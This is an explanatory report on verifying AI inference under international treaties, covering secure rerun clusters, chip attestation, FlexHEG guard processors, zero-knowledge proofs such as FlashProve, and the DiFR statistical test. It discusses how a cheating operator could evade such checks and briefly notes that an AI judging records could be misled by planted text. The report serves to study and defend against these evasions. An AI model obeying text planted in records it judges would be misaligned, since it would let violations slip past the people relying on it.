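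During a check, the Verifier's computers hold the Prover's weights and its customers' conversations. With an ordinary network connection, a compromised computer could send these to the Verifier's government. Each set of computers therefore connects to the outside only through a few one-way optical fibres. The fibre that brings in the Verifier's choices has a laser only at the sending end and a light sensor only at the receiving end, so no data can travel back. Results leave through a relay that the Prover controls and that removes any signals hidden in the light or its timing.

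Simple glass splitters copy the light on these fibres, so each side can watch everything that crosses. A splitter can be just strands of glass fused together, so an inspector can check it under a microscope, which would not be feasible for a modern processor.

Small leaks matter more in this cluster than in the rest of the data centre. Cankaya would tolerate a small flow of hidden data from the Prover's main servers, because it would be too slow for useful secret work. But the Verifier's computers in the cluster can read the Prover's secrets, and leaking a single bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question about a customer or a military plan.

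#### Guarding against a corrupt computer

The cluster compares the outputs of the three sets and releases nothing unless they match. Suppose the Prover has secretly altered the Verifier's computers to approve a forbidden model. The third party's computers still report a violation, and the disagreement starts an investigation. An attacker who corrupts only one set can block a verdict but cannot forge one. A cheating Prover already controls its own set, so it would have to corrupt both of the others in the same way to forge a verdict. The comparison also protects an honest Prover, because if a Verifier's computer hid a customer's name in its output, that output would no longer match the others.

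All this depends on the three sets not sharing the same flaw, so they need different suppliers and as little common code as possible. That is difficult for AI chips, which only a few companies make. Cankaya would therefore let each side use fast chips it does not trust, supervised by a small, simple computer it does trust. The small computer gives the chips the inputs but not the result the Prover recorded, then compares their output with that result. The chips can't fake a match without knowing the recorded result, so they have to do the work.

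This arrangement is harder to combine with the parallel rerun, because the chips in that rerun receive the finished answer at the start. A corrupt chip could just report that every token looks right. The small computer would need to withhold something else, such as a short summary of the model's internal state, and the Prover would have to record that summary during the original run. Cankaya's own example works this way, but the record must then contain more than questions and answers.

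Nuclear arms control provides some precedent. Cankaya cites CIVET, a system that analyses radiation readings from warheads and shows inspectors only a go or no-go result. But Cankaya reports that researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides in a nuclear treaty can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Rerunning a language model takes far more complex machines.

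The design protects the Prover's secrets better than the Verifier's. Cankaya mentions checking that both sides have signed a piece of software before the cluster runs it, and a Prover that has to sign a test will probably insist on reading it. The Verifier then couldn't follow the advice of Harack and colleagues to keep some tests secret. Rechecking old records with new tests makes up for some of this, because even a Prover that has read all of this year's tests has to commit to its records before next year's tests exist.

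#### What is still missing

Several problems with the cluster are unsolved. Cankaya asks how to power it securely, how to install each side's computers, how to load data and software, and how much leakage from faults and retries would be acceptable. The small supervising computers may need custom-made chips. If the cluster uses AI to judge the meaning of records, that AI must resist text planted in a record to mislead it.

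The number of clusters is another open question. If every data centre has its own cluster, confidential data never has to leave the site, but the two sides have many places to guard, and a leak from any of them could be serious. A few shared clusters would be easier to guard, but the Prover would have to send its most sensitive records between sites.

### From an early proposal to prototypes

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed an early version of this approach for training instead of inference. AI chips would occasionally save a copy of the weights in their memory. The Prover would keep a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model, and would give the Verifier hashes of it. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips. For each saved copy, the Prover and the Verifier would together rerun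 the training from the transcript and check that it produced the same weights.

Occasional copies of the weights are enough for checking training because a large run occupies hundreds or thousands of chips for weeks or months, and a random inspection has a good chance of finding traces of it. Inference takes seconds and does not change the weights. A saved copy could show which model was on a chip, but not what anyone had asked it, so the later design records every request. Shavit also relied on security features inside the chips and acknowledged that many chips already sold lack them. Cankaya's system is meant to fit existing data centres without new AI chips.

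The closest thing to a working version is a pilot by Amodo, a hardware engineering company in Sheffield. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a system that combines network taps with DiFR on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The company is also working on packet hashing, tap design and ways to wipe a machine's memory. Tom Milton, who runs Amodo, wrote in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* in August 2026 that the company was still building the pilot. He suggested that the British government's AI Security Institute could test it by trying to disguise training as inference.

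The methods for comparing reruns are further along than the secure infrastructure for running them. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* summarises a status report by Amodo that found significant progress on the algorithms. The report graded rerun server security, results reporting, tap installation and physical audits as "not on track". Nobody had yet begun to test a rerun system for weaknesses by attacking it.

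The start-up Lucid Computing hopes to have its system tested with such attacks within 18 months. It is setting up two servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each at a government-funded research institute. The institute chooses how to attack the system without telling Lucid in advance, and the results will be public even if the system fails. The first version differs from Cankaya's design because it relies on attestation and measurements such as power use, and does not keep the full traffic. Lucid intends to add prototypes of reruns later. It acknowledges that 16 chips are not a frontier cluster and that nobody has worked out how to expand from two servers to a hundred thousand chips.

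The field is small. Milton estimates that about 15 engineers work on it full time worldwide, and that total spending so far on technical verification for international agreements is less than £15 million. Milton was arguing for more British funding, which might benefit Amodo, so these figures come from an interested party. But if they are roughly right, the lack of a finished cluster is weak evidence that one cannot be built, because hardly anyone has tried.

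## The case for live checks by trusted hardware

Sampled records may expose a violation only weeks after it happened, and they depend on network taps and a secure cluster that nobody has finished building. Many chips already in data centres can provide evidence while the model is answering, by signing a statement about the software and model they have loaded. If the Prover cannot forge the chip's signature, its machines can no longer easily report a false fingerprint of the model.

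### From a sealed key to a signed report

Suppose a treaty allows only approved models, and the Prover switches on a server to run one. The manufacturer has sealed a secret number, called a private key, inside the server's chip, and the chip's owner is not supposed to be able to read it. The chip signs messages with this key, and anyone can check the signatures with a matching public key that the manufacturer vouches for. Engineers call the sealed key a root of trust because the rest of the check relies on it.

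When the server starts, a feature called secure boot makes the chip refuse any system software that lacks an approved signature. The chip's vendor normally approves the software, but Baker and colleagues think the vendor could transfer this authority to a Verifier. Since system software controls what the chip does afterwards, secure boot could force a chip to keep logs its owner would prefer not to keep.

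The hardware then hashes the software it has loaded, a step known as measurement. That software can hash the model's weights as it loads them, so a change to the software or the weights will produce a different hash.

Next, the Verifier sends the server a random number. The hardware puts this number and the hashes into a short report and signs it. The random number prevents the Prover from reusing an old report. Finally, the Verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with its list of approved software and models. The Verifier can do all this from another country, without seeing the weights. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes servers that need two such reports, one from the Intel main processor and one from the Nvidia AI chip. The AI chip releases the keys for its encrypted connections only after the reports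 pass.

This exchange is attestation. By itself it describes one moment, and the Prover might swap the software a minute later. Confidential computing is meant to prevent that. It encrypts data on its way between the main processor and the AI chip, and it stops the server's operator from reading or altering the protected memory. The Verifier can also keep asking. Harack and colleagues suggest that chips could answer a cryptographic challenge every few seconds, which would leave the Prover little time to tamper with one unnoticed. (AI chips often break down, so a chip that stops answering is not proof of cheating.)

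The hardware can sign individual answers too. Baker and colleagues describe certificates confirming that a particular model produced a particular text from a particular input, and a limited version is already open source. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI's account of a meeting of over 100 specialists, Anthropic has committed to building a prototype whose signatures tie outputs to specific weights. A gateway at the edge of the data centre could hold back every answer that lacked a valid signature from an approved model. That would be in-flight verification in the full sense. Hashing and signing a short text also takes much less time than generating it.

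In July 2025, Harack and colleagues considered attestation the only proof of inference fast enough to use at scale, but less robust than slower methods such as zero-knowledge proofs.

Confidential computing could also keep the Verifier's tests secret while they run beside the model. The Prover and the Verifier would each encrypt their data so that only one agreed program, on specified hardware, could open it. Both could read the program beforehand to check that it released only a pass or a fail. The British government's AI Security Institute has piloted a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, but they used it to evaluate a model rather than check live traffic.

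### The cost on current chips

Confidential computing barely slows the arithmetic. In *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), Yin and Wang ran 96,000 matrix multiplications in a row on an Nvidia B300 chip. The run took 7,029 milliseconds without confidential computing and 7,038 with it. The slowdown occurs when data or instructions pass between the main processor and the AI chip. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that these transfers were also an important source of delay on Nvidia's previous generation of chips, Hopper.

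Asad and Grunseid found that on an Nvidia B200, each instruction to start a piece of work took about 3.5 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In one test, the serving software sent about 185 of these instructions for every forward pass, so protection lengthened each pass from 4.5 milliseconds to 6.8. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording the whole sequence of instructions once and replaying it with a single command.

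Chips working in a group also encrypt the data they send each other, which reduced the capacity of the links between them by 10 to 18 per cent. Overall output fell by much less, because most of a model's running time goes on other work.

| Chips | Set-up | Output lost |
|---|---|---|
| One B200 (Asad and Grunseid) | Standard software | 34 to 39% |
| One B200 | Adapted software | Under 1% |
| Four B200s | Adapted software | About 1.5% |
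| Eight B200s | Adapted software | About 3% |
| One B300 (Yin and Wang) | Standard software | 13 to 27% in most tests of text generation |
| One B300 | Simpler scheduling | About 1%, or 5% for a model with many sub-networks |

The last row understates the loss. Yin and Wang removed most of it by turning off a feature that overlaps one step with the next. That feature speeds up an unprotected chip, but they turned it off on both chips for the comparison. The protected chip was still about 9 per cent slower than the fastest unprotected set-up (4,104 tokens a second instead of 4,522).

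The loss with eight chips also depends on the length of the answers. Asad and Grunseid's eight-chip group lost about 14 per cent of its output with answers of 256 tokens, but only a few per cent with answers of 2,048 tokens. Faster chips may make the problem worse, because the transfers do not speed up with the arithmetic. Yin and Wang found that the same software lost about 10 per cent on a slower Nvidia chip and 26 per cent on the B300.

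Both teams work for companies in the confidential computing business, so they have an interest in reporting small losses, but they also published the large ones. A loss of 3 per cent means the operator needs about 3 per cent more chips to provide the same service. That is well within Cankaya's limit of 10 per cent for the cost of verification, though above the ideal of 1 per cent. Neither team timed the attestation exchange, but a server needs a full exchange only when it loads a model. Loading can also be slow. A model with 120 billion weights took 287 seconds to load onto a protected B300 with standard software, but Yin and Wang cut this to 8.4 seconds.

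### What a valid report shows

A valid report shows that a genuine chip, with its protection switched on, had loaded software and weights with the listed hashes when it received the Verifier's random number. For a rule that only approved models may run, this is most of what the Verifier needs to know about that chip. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, current methods can feasibly prove which model version is running. Such proof is also commercially useful, since a developer can use it to check that nobody inside the company has altered a model in service.

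The same report can support other rules, because the list of approved software can include more than the model. If the approved software includes a token counter or a content filter, the Prover cannot switch it off without changing the hash. Attestation therefore removes much of the doubt about filters that the operator runs itself.

A valid report does not show that the filter makes good decisions. A hash identifies a program but not its quality, so somebody still has to read the code and look for flaws. If the filter misclassifies a request for nerve-agent instructions as homework, the server will give a forbidden answer and still produce a valid report. A rule about users is even harder to check, since the chip cannot identify who is behind an account.

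A report also describes only the chips that take part. Suppose a data centre has 1,000 chips and the Verifier receives valid reports from 990. The other ten may be broken or running a forbidden model. On today's chips the operator can turn the protection off, as Asad and Grunseid did for their comparisons. Baker and colleagues outline a stricter version in which secure boot is permanent and the chip must issue a certificate for all its work, so that the Prover could not leave any of it out. Even this version would not reveal a chip the Verifier did not know about.

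### Checking a whole group of chips

Because a large model is spread over many chips, each chip can report only on its own share. If the Prover replaced the weights on just one of the 32 chips in the larger LMSYS test, the reports from the other 31 could still be accurate, even though the group was running a different model. The Verifier therefore needs a report from every chip in the group and a list of the correct hash for each share. It also needs to know that the chips are connected in the declared way, since results from an undeclared machine could otherwise enter partway through the calculation.

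Nvidia's Blackwell generation partly provides this. It can protect groups of two, four or eight chips together and encrypt the traffic between them. But Yin and Wang found that although the outside user can check each chip and see whether the links are working, they cannot check the program that configures the switches between the chips, or the routing tables that determine where the traffic goes. The server's owner controls both, and under a treaty that owner is the Prover rather than a cloud company the customer has chosen to pay. Yin and Wang suggest moving the program into a protected environment that can produce its own reports, and having the hardware sign the routing tables.

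The largest models may need more than one server. A server with eight B200s has about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes up 1.6 terabytes at one byte per weight. It would fit on eight of the newer B300s, or on the B200s in a more compressed form. Neither team measured protected traffic between servers, which Asad and Grunseid expect to be structurally harder than traffic within one. *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that current confidential computing is typically unsuitable for running the most powerful models, whose weights fill several terabytes. Harack and colleagues called attestation fast enough for use at scale, but they were comparing it with other proofs, which doesn't show whether it works across a group of 32 chips or more.

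### FlexHEG: a guard around an untrusted chip

Attestation relies on the AI chip's reports about itself. In 2024, James Petrie and colleagues instead proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), which would place a small secure processor next to the AI chip and enclose both in a tamper-evident case. Data would reach the AI chip only through the secure processor, which could hash the weights on their way in, read the requests and answers, and compare them with the agreed rules.

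The secure processor can block work as well as report it, for example by not passing on weights that are not on the approved list. It could also require a licence that expires after a set time, so that a server hidden from inspectors would eventually stop working. Because the rules are software, the parties could agree on new ones after the hardware had been built.

This approach is attractive mainly because nobody has to trust the AI chip. Harack and colleagues point out that states could therefore use the fastest chips available, even though nobody can inspect them. The secure processor does not need to be as fast, so its makers could use an older, simpler manufacturing process that both sides can examine, or the two sides could build it together.

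A slower guard processor can compare a hash or count tokens while the model runs, but judging an answer's meaning may require another large model, which would not fit on it. It can also monitor only what enters and leaves the AI chip. A chip with a hidden flaw could accept the approved weights and then calculate something else, and the guard processor would need to repeat some of the work to detect this. For a large model, it would have to monitor everything entering and leaving a whole pod of chips.

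Blocking is politically sensitive. A state that can switch off a rival's chips could do so as an attack during a crisis, so the rival will not want to install the mechanism. One answer is to require several parties to approve any shutdown. Baker and colleagues propose another for licences. The Prover would issue them from a small set of its own machines while the Verifier watched, so the Verifier would know how many chips had licences but could not refuse one.

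FlexHEG does not yet exist as a product for data centres. Harack and colleagues describe it as speculative and estimate that the protected hardware needs several years of work. Baker and colleagues expect that devices able to read all traffic between AI chips would require changes to the surrounding hardware, much of which is proprietary. FlexHEG therefore supports the case for live checks in future data centres more than in today's.

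### Trusting a rival's chip

The most serious objection to attestation is that a rival state cannot inspect an advanced chip. Such a chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to image them all without destroying the chip. Inspectors could take a sample of chips apart, but they would learn little about the rest, because there is no known way to prove that two chips are identical. Manufacturers would also resist factory inspections, since their designs and methods are among the industry's most valuable secrets.

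Who bears the risk depends on who made the chip. If an American company runs its models on Nvidia chips, a Chinese Verifier has to consider that the American government might make Nvidia help forge the reports. If a Chinese company uses the same chips, an American Verifier has less reason to doubt the reports, but the Chinese company may fear that the chips secretly leak its data. Switching to chips from Huawei, which has also worked on confidential computing, would ease that fear, but the American Verifier would then have to consider that the Chinese government might make Huawei help forge the reports. Attestation therefore works best where both parties trust the manufacturer, such as when an American regulator checks an American company that uses American chips.

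Rivals could stop relying on the AI chip, as they would with FlexHEG, or run attestation alongside a separate system that does not depend on the same manufacturer. Harack and colleagues propose the second option, combining attestation with hashes of the network traffic. To hide a forbidden model, the Prover would then have to forge the chip's signature and also avoid detection when the recorded traffic is later rerun.

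Physical attacks are another concern. Baker and colleagues report a mixed record for hardware security, and researchers with physical access to devices have defeated current protections. The Prover owns the building, so it has all the access it wants. But a treaty can provide defences that ordinary cloud customers lack, such as inspectors, cameras and sealed enclosures. Even a modest chance that an inspector will find a broken seal may deter the Prover, so these defences do not have to stop every attack. An attack that leaves no trace remains a danger, and nobody can say with confidence how likely that is.

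Chips older than Nvidia's Hopper generation, announced in 2022, lack this form of confidential computing, and manufacturers cannot add it afterwards. Newer chips can also have permanent flaws, because an update can fix some problems in the system software but not a mistake in the silicon. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Harack and colleagues expect that if states wanted a new security feature, several years would pass before chips with it made up a meaningful part of the world's AI hardware.

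States could start without waiting for all of that, using the features on existing chips in the data centres that matter most. Harack and colleagues think that a crash programme could bring politically acceptable verification to a small number of key data centres in about a year, and that wider coverage would take one to three years of intense work. Older chips would meanwhile need outside checks, such as network taps. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that existing chips may prove secure enough despite their weaknesses, but note that leading security researchers rarely get to test such chips before they go on sale. More such testing would show fairly cheaply whether the chips are good enough, and could begin before any treaty exists.

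## The case for cryptographic proofs

A chip's signature is only as trustworthy as the company that made the chip, and rivals may not agree on which company to trust. A zero-knowledge proof does not require the Verifier to trust the Prover's hardware. The proof is a file that the Prover calculates from a finished inference. A Prover that ran a different model has practically no chance of producing a file that passes, no matter how it has tampered with its chips. The Verifier checks the file on its own computer and does not need the weights.

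The Prover doesn't have to trust the Verifier's machines either, because its secrets never reach them. Proofs could therefore replace the most delicate part of Cankaya's design, the cluster where the Verifier's computers read the Prover's records. Cankaya treats proofs as a tentative "plan B" for that step, if they mature.

### How a proof is made

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype in which the Prover first commits to the model's weights. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the commitment takes about 39 minutes per model and then covers roughly 16 million requests.

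Next, the Prover rewrites the forward pass as arithmetic in a finite field, which here means whole numbers that wrap round at a fixed prime, much as hours wrap round at 12. *Sable* uses the prime 2,130,706,433. Field arithmetic is exact, so an equation either holds or fails. However, a false sum can look right once it has wrapped, so the designers have to keep every quantity small enough to prevent this.

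Most of the forward pass is matrix multiplication, in which every output is a sum of products. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the usual way to prove such sums, a method called sumcheck. Suppose the Prover claims that 8,192 terms add up to *v*. Since 8,192 is 2^13, thirteen binary digits are enough to label each term, and the terms can be written as values of a polynomial *g*(*x*₁, …, *x*₁₃) in which every *x* is 0 or 1. The Prover sends a short polynomial *g*₁(*X*), which should be the sum of *g* over all the other digits with *X* in place of *x*₁. The Verifier checks that

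*g*₁(0) + *g*₁(1) = *v*.

The Verifier then picks a random number *r* and asks the Prover to show that the terms with *x*₁ = *r* add up to *g*₁(*r*). The next round does the same for *x*₂. Each round halves the number of terms, and after 13 rounds only one value is left, which the Verifier can check against the commitment.

If *v* is false, the Prover has to send a false *g*₁ to pass the first check. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree on at most two points, and *Sable* draws *r* from about 2^124 possibilities. The false polynomial will therefore almost certainly differ from the true one at *r*, which leaves the Prover with another false claim to defend in the next round. This repeats until the claim contradicts the commitment. The Prover can do all this without contacting the other side by deriving each *r* from a hash of everything it has sent so far, which turns the exchange into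 one file that anyone can check later.

Some steps are not sums, such as softmax, which uses exponentials to turn a model's raw scores into proportions. For these, the Prover commits to a table of all valid input-output pairs and proves that every pair it used is in the table. The main table in *Sable* has 67 million rows, and a proof for 4,096 tokens looks up about 108 billion values.

Finally, the Prover has to show that each layer's input is the previous layer's output. *NanoZK* (2026) gives each layer its own proof and links the layers with a chain of commitments.

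To hide the weights, a zero-knowledge system must also use random numbers to mask the values it sends. FlashProve does this, but *Sable* does not yet. Without masking, secret weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs.

The Verifier still has to trust the mathematics and its own checking program. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove that the FlashProve protocol is sound. However, Pogorelec reports that the team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match.

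### Where the cost comes from

The matrix multiplications are fairly quick to prove. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) timed the proofs for each kind of operation in four models with between 1 and 2 billion weights, on a text of 512 tokens. The multiplications by the models' weights took 4 to 6 seconds in total, while softmax alone took 56 to 64 per cent of the proving time. Softmax works on pairs of tokens, so its share grows with the length of the text. *Sable* needed 253 seconds for four texts of 4,096 tokens and 398 seconds for a single text of 16,384 tokens, the same total length.

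The proof must also account for every intermediate value, and the Prover has to encode and hash all of them. For the 16,384-token text, there were about 600 billion of these values, nearly twenty times the number of weights in the model. They do not fit in the machine's memory, so the software processes the model one layer at a time.

The third source of overhead is a mismatch between AI chips and the arithmetic used in proofs. AI chips are fast because they multiply short numbers, often of 8 or 16 bits, and round the results. Proofs use field elements, which have between 31 and about 256 bits and cannot be rounded. Xia and colleagues note that until very recently, proving software did not use the fastest circuits on these chips.

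Most systems deal with the rounding by proving a substitute model that uses only whole numbers. In *Sable*, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open Chinese model, scored 81.8 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 83.2 per cent for the original. It chose the same next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions, so its texts soon diverge from the original's. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that an honest operator serving the original model will sometimes be unable to produce a valid proof. A treaty could require operators to serve the whole-number version, but they would lose some accuracy and speed.

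### From zkLLM to FlashProve

In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang published zkLLM, which could prove that a model with up to 13 billion weights had computed its output correctly. For the largest model, a proof covering 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip. The forward pass needs about 53 trillion operations, which that chip can do in well under a second, so the proof probably took a few thousand times longer than the forward pass.

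Proving has become much faster since then. The last column of the table, based on figures in *Sable*, adjusts for model size and text length, counting only the weights the model uses for each token.

| System | Model | Tokens | Proving time | Seconds per billion weights and thousand tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 2,048 | 803 s | 30 |
| *Sable* (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 0.69 |
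| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion, of which 16 billion in use | 24 texts of 1,024 | 223 s | 0.56 |

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof of Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. At its rate of about 110 tokens a second, FlashProve would take about nine seconds. Part of the gain comes from newer chips, but most of it probably comes from better methods.

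For Qwen2.5-32B, the slowdown against ordinary inference is easy to calculate. The proof took 92.5 seconds, and the same chip did the inference itself, with the whole-number model, in 1.86 seconds:

92.5 ÷ 1.86 ≈ 50.

The factor is about 90 when compared with standard serving software, which is faster. Nearly all of the 4,096 tokens in this test were prompt. The factor would be lower for long answers, because a chip takes longer to write a token than to read one, while the proof takes about the same time either way. Pogorelec gives similar figures for FlashProve, which takes 72 times the normal chip time, or 94 times under the heaviest load.

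FlashProve also proves less than one might infer from these numbers. By default, each proof confirms only the one token that follows a text, though an optional mode checks every token of a reply to a looser standard. FlashProve does not check the random draw a model normally uses to pick tokens, and it can't handle texts longer than 1,024 tokens.

These speeds rule out proving every answer live for now. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports 17.4 tokens a second for a single request, so a user would wait about a minute for the proof of a 1,024-token text and another 17 seconds for the check. Proving 24 requests together is cheaper per request but takes almost four minutes. More chips might shorten the wait, but they would not lower the cost. Proving costs 72 times as much as inference, so proving everything would have to become about 720 times cheaper to meet Cankaya's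 limit of 10 per cent. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that real-time proofs for frontier models look increasingly plausible in the coming years. Given the progress since 2024, that seems reasonable for the delay, but the cost has further to fall than the delay does.

### Proving a random sample

The Prover can avoid most of the computation by proving only a small share of its answers. At FlashProve's speed, a single H100 could prove 3,000 requests in under eight hours, enough to probably catch violations that occur in one in a thousand answers. Proving 3 million of a billion answers a day, as in the earlier example, would keep about 320 H100s busy, equal to roughly 22 per cent of the hardware needed to serve the answers.

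As with reruns, the Prover must commit to all its answers before it learns which ones to prove, so sampled proofs are a way to check answers afterwards. Each proof costs the Prover perhaps 70 times more than a rerun, but it doesn't need the trusted cluster, so the Prover can keep its secrets to itself.

Song proposes sampling within each answer instead. The operator serves the original model with its usual rounded arithmetic, while software records intermediate results. After sending the reply, the operator commits to the record and proves only a random selection of steps, each to within a rounding tolerance. This removes the need for a whole-number substitute. If a hash of the commitment selects the steps, a cheating operator can privately try many slightly different commitments until the selection misses the false steps, so Song requires 315 samples. If a random number from outside selects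 them, 153 samples are enough, though for a less strict guarantee. In a treaty, the Verifier could supply that number.

The drawback is a large tolerance for partial cheating. At Song's default settings, an operator could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. This is enough to catch an operator who swaps in another model, since nearly every step would then be wrong, but it could miss a single forbidden paragraph in an answer. Lowering the tolerated fraction to a tenth takes 2,073 samples, about 6.6 times as many as the default.

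*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a faster method. The Prover commits to all the intermediate values, then reveals those along a path through the network for the Verifier to check. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds in a test, and checking takes about 12 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof for the same 7-billion-weight model. However, the Verifier sees some of the model's actual weights and may miss a change outside that path.

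### A proposal for training

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a similar scheme for training. Before the run, the developer publishes hashes of its data, its starting weights and a description of the model, which itself stays secret. During the run, the chips hash six intermediate results per layer at every step, and network taps hash the traffic between machines. An auditor then picks a step at random, and the developer reruns it from saved weights and proves that the results match the hashes. The proof checks a random sample of the operations, using the chips' own rounded arithmetic, so it needs no substitute model.

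For a model of 405 billion weights, they estimate that this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training. Most of that comes from making the chips give exactly the same result every time, which slowed a small test on eight chips by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent. They contrast their total with an earlier estimate from Baker and colleagues that proofs would make training about 500,000 times more expensive, but their own figure covers only repeatable arithmetic, hashing and storage, and leaves out the cost of the proofs. Nobody has built the whole system. They list thirteen open problems and expect a proof of concept to take about three years.

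Some of this would be easier for inference. Much of the slowdown from repeatable arithmetic occurs in the backward pass, which works out how to change the weights during training. Inference has no backward pass. Its weights also stay fixed, so the operator needs one saved copy instead of one for every training step.

Other parts would be harder. An operator cannot commit to users' questions in advance, the way a developer can commit to its training data. The proposal does not yet cover models with many sub-networks, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, or the traffic between chips inside a server. If an operator slices each layer across several chips, current software for repeatable communication wastes 64 to 89 per cent of the links' capacity. As with Shavit's scheme, a long training run also gives an auditor many more chances to catch a violation than a single answer does. The low overhead is therefore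 encouraging for inference, but it is not an estimate of the overhead of inference checks.

### Forbidden content and unproved work

A proof confirms that a committed model gives a certain answer to a certain prompt. It is equally valid whether the answer is a poem or instructions for making a nerve agent. The Prover could also run an agreed content filter on the text and prove the filter's result without revealing the text. As with attestation, this would show that the filter ran, but not that its result was correct.

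The Verifier also needs to know that the committed weights belong to an approved model. For an open model, anyone can recompute the commitment in *Sable*. For secret weights, someone both sides trust would have to compare the commitment with the model that passed the tests.

Proofs also cover only the work that the Prover submits. Song points out that a proof shows the operator has a valid record of the computation, but not which chips did what. Razzaq lists enforcing a rule that operators serve only approved models as one use for FlashProve. To do that, a regulator would have to match the proofs, or the commitments it samples from, with everything that leaves the data centre. Even then, the regulator could miss a forbidden model that the Prover's own staff use inside the building, because its output might never leave.

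## Can a rerun tell honest work from altered work?

After-the-fact verification needs a rerun that honest records pass and false ones fail. But two honest runs of the same model on the same question can give different answers. The trusted cluster has to tolerate some of these differences or honest records will fail, but the Prover may be able to hide a violation among the differences it tolerates. Some researchers have therefore built statistical tests that separate ordinary noise from larger changes, while others try to make the rerun match exactly.

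### Why honest runs differ

A chip rounds as it adds, so the order of an addition can change the result. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004:

(1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 = 1.00

1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) = 1.01

In the first line, each small number disappears in the rounding. In the second, the small numbers first add up to 0.008, and adding 1 gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. Real chips keep more digits during a sum, but they often round the total to about this precision.

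Every output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of thousands of products. A low-level routine called a kernel adds them up, and the serving software has several kernels to choose from. One might add 8,192 products in sequence. Another might split them into four groups, add up each group on a different part of the chip, and add the four totals. Splitting helps when the batch is small, because it keeps more of the chip busy. The choice of kernel therefore depends on how many requests are in the batch, so one user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service.

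Research by the American company Thinking Machines Lab, summarised by Willison (2025), found that outputs differ between runs mainly because the load on the server changes, and with it the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also names batch size as the largest source of the differences. Engineers used to blame the unpredictable order in which the parallel parts of a chip finish their work. The newer explanation is better for verification, because an operator can log the batch size but could hardly log the timing of every part of a chip.

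The type of chip also matters because the hardware fixes part of the order. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes a calculation that comes to 0 on Nvidia's L40S chip and 0.0020 on its A100.

These differences only slightly change the scores a model gives to possible next tokens, so the model usually picks the same token. Occasionally two tokens are almost tied, and the rounding changes which one it picks. Every later token depends on the text so far, so the rest of the answer changes too. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in changing batches. The two versions of an answer usually matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most had almost nothing in common.

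A rerun over the recorded text avoids this chain reaction, because a near-tie causes only one mismatch.

### DiFR: a statistical test

The comparison also has to reproduce the random draw that picks each token. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the software generates a random number for every token in the vocabulary, multiplies it by the temperature setting, and adds it to the model's score for that token. It then picks the token with the highest total. A starting value called the seed determines all the random numbers. A Verifier that uses the same seed gets the same random numbers, so a rerun of honest work can differ from the original only through rounding.

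The token version of the method, Token-DiFR, then calculates a gap for every token in the record:

gap = (highest total in the rerun) − (total of the recorded token in the rerun)

Suppose the rerun gives "soil" a total of 5.50, "earth" 5.48 and "piano" 2.10. If the recorded word is "soil", the gap between its total and the highest total is zero. If it is "earth", the gap is 0.02, which rounding could easily explain. If it is "piano", the gap is 3.40, which rounding is unlikely to explain. The method caps very large gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens, and compares the average with a threshold based on runs known to be honest. Over 98 per cent of tokens in honest runs matched exactly.

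Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, on Nvidia A100 and H200 chips, generating about a million tokens for each set-up. Their alterations included storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 16, storing the model's intermediate results (its cache) in 8 bits, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, and using the wrong seed. The next table shows the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three. A value of 1 means the test separated honest from altered work perfectly, and 0.5 means it did no better than guessing. The values count only thresholds that reject at most 1 per cent of honest batches.

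| Tokens examined together | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

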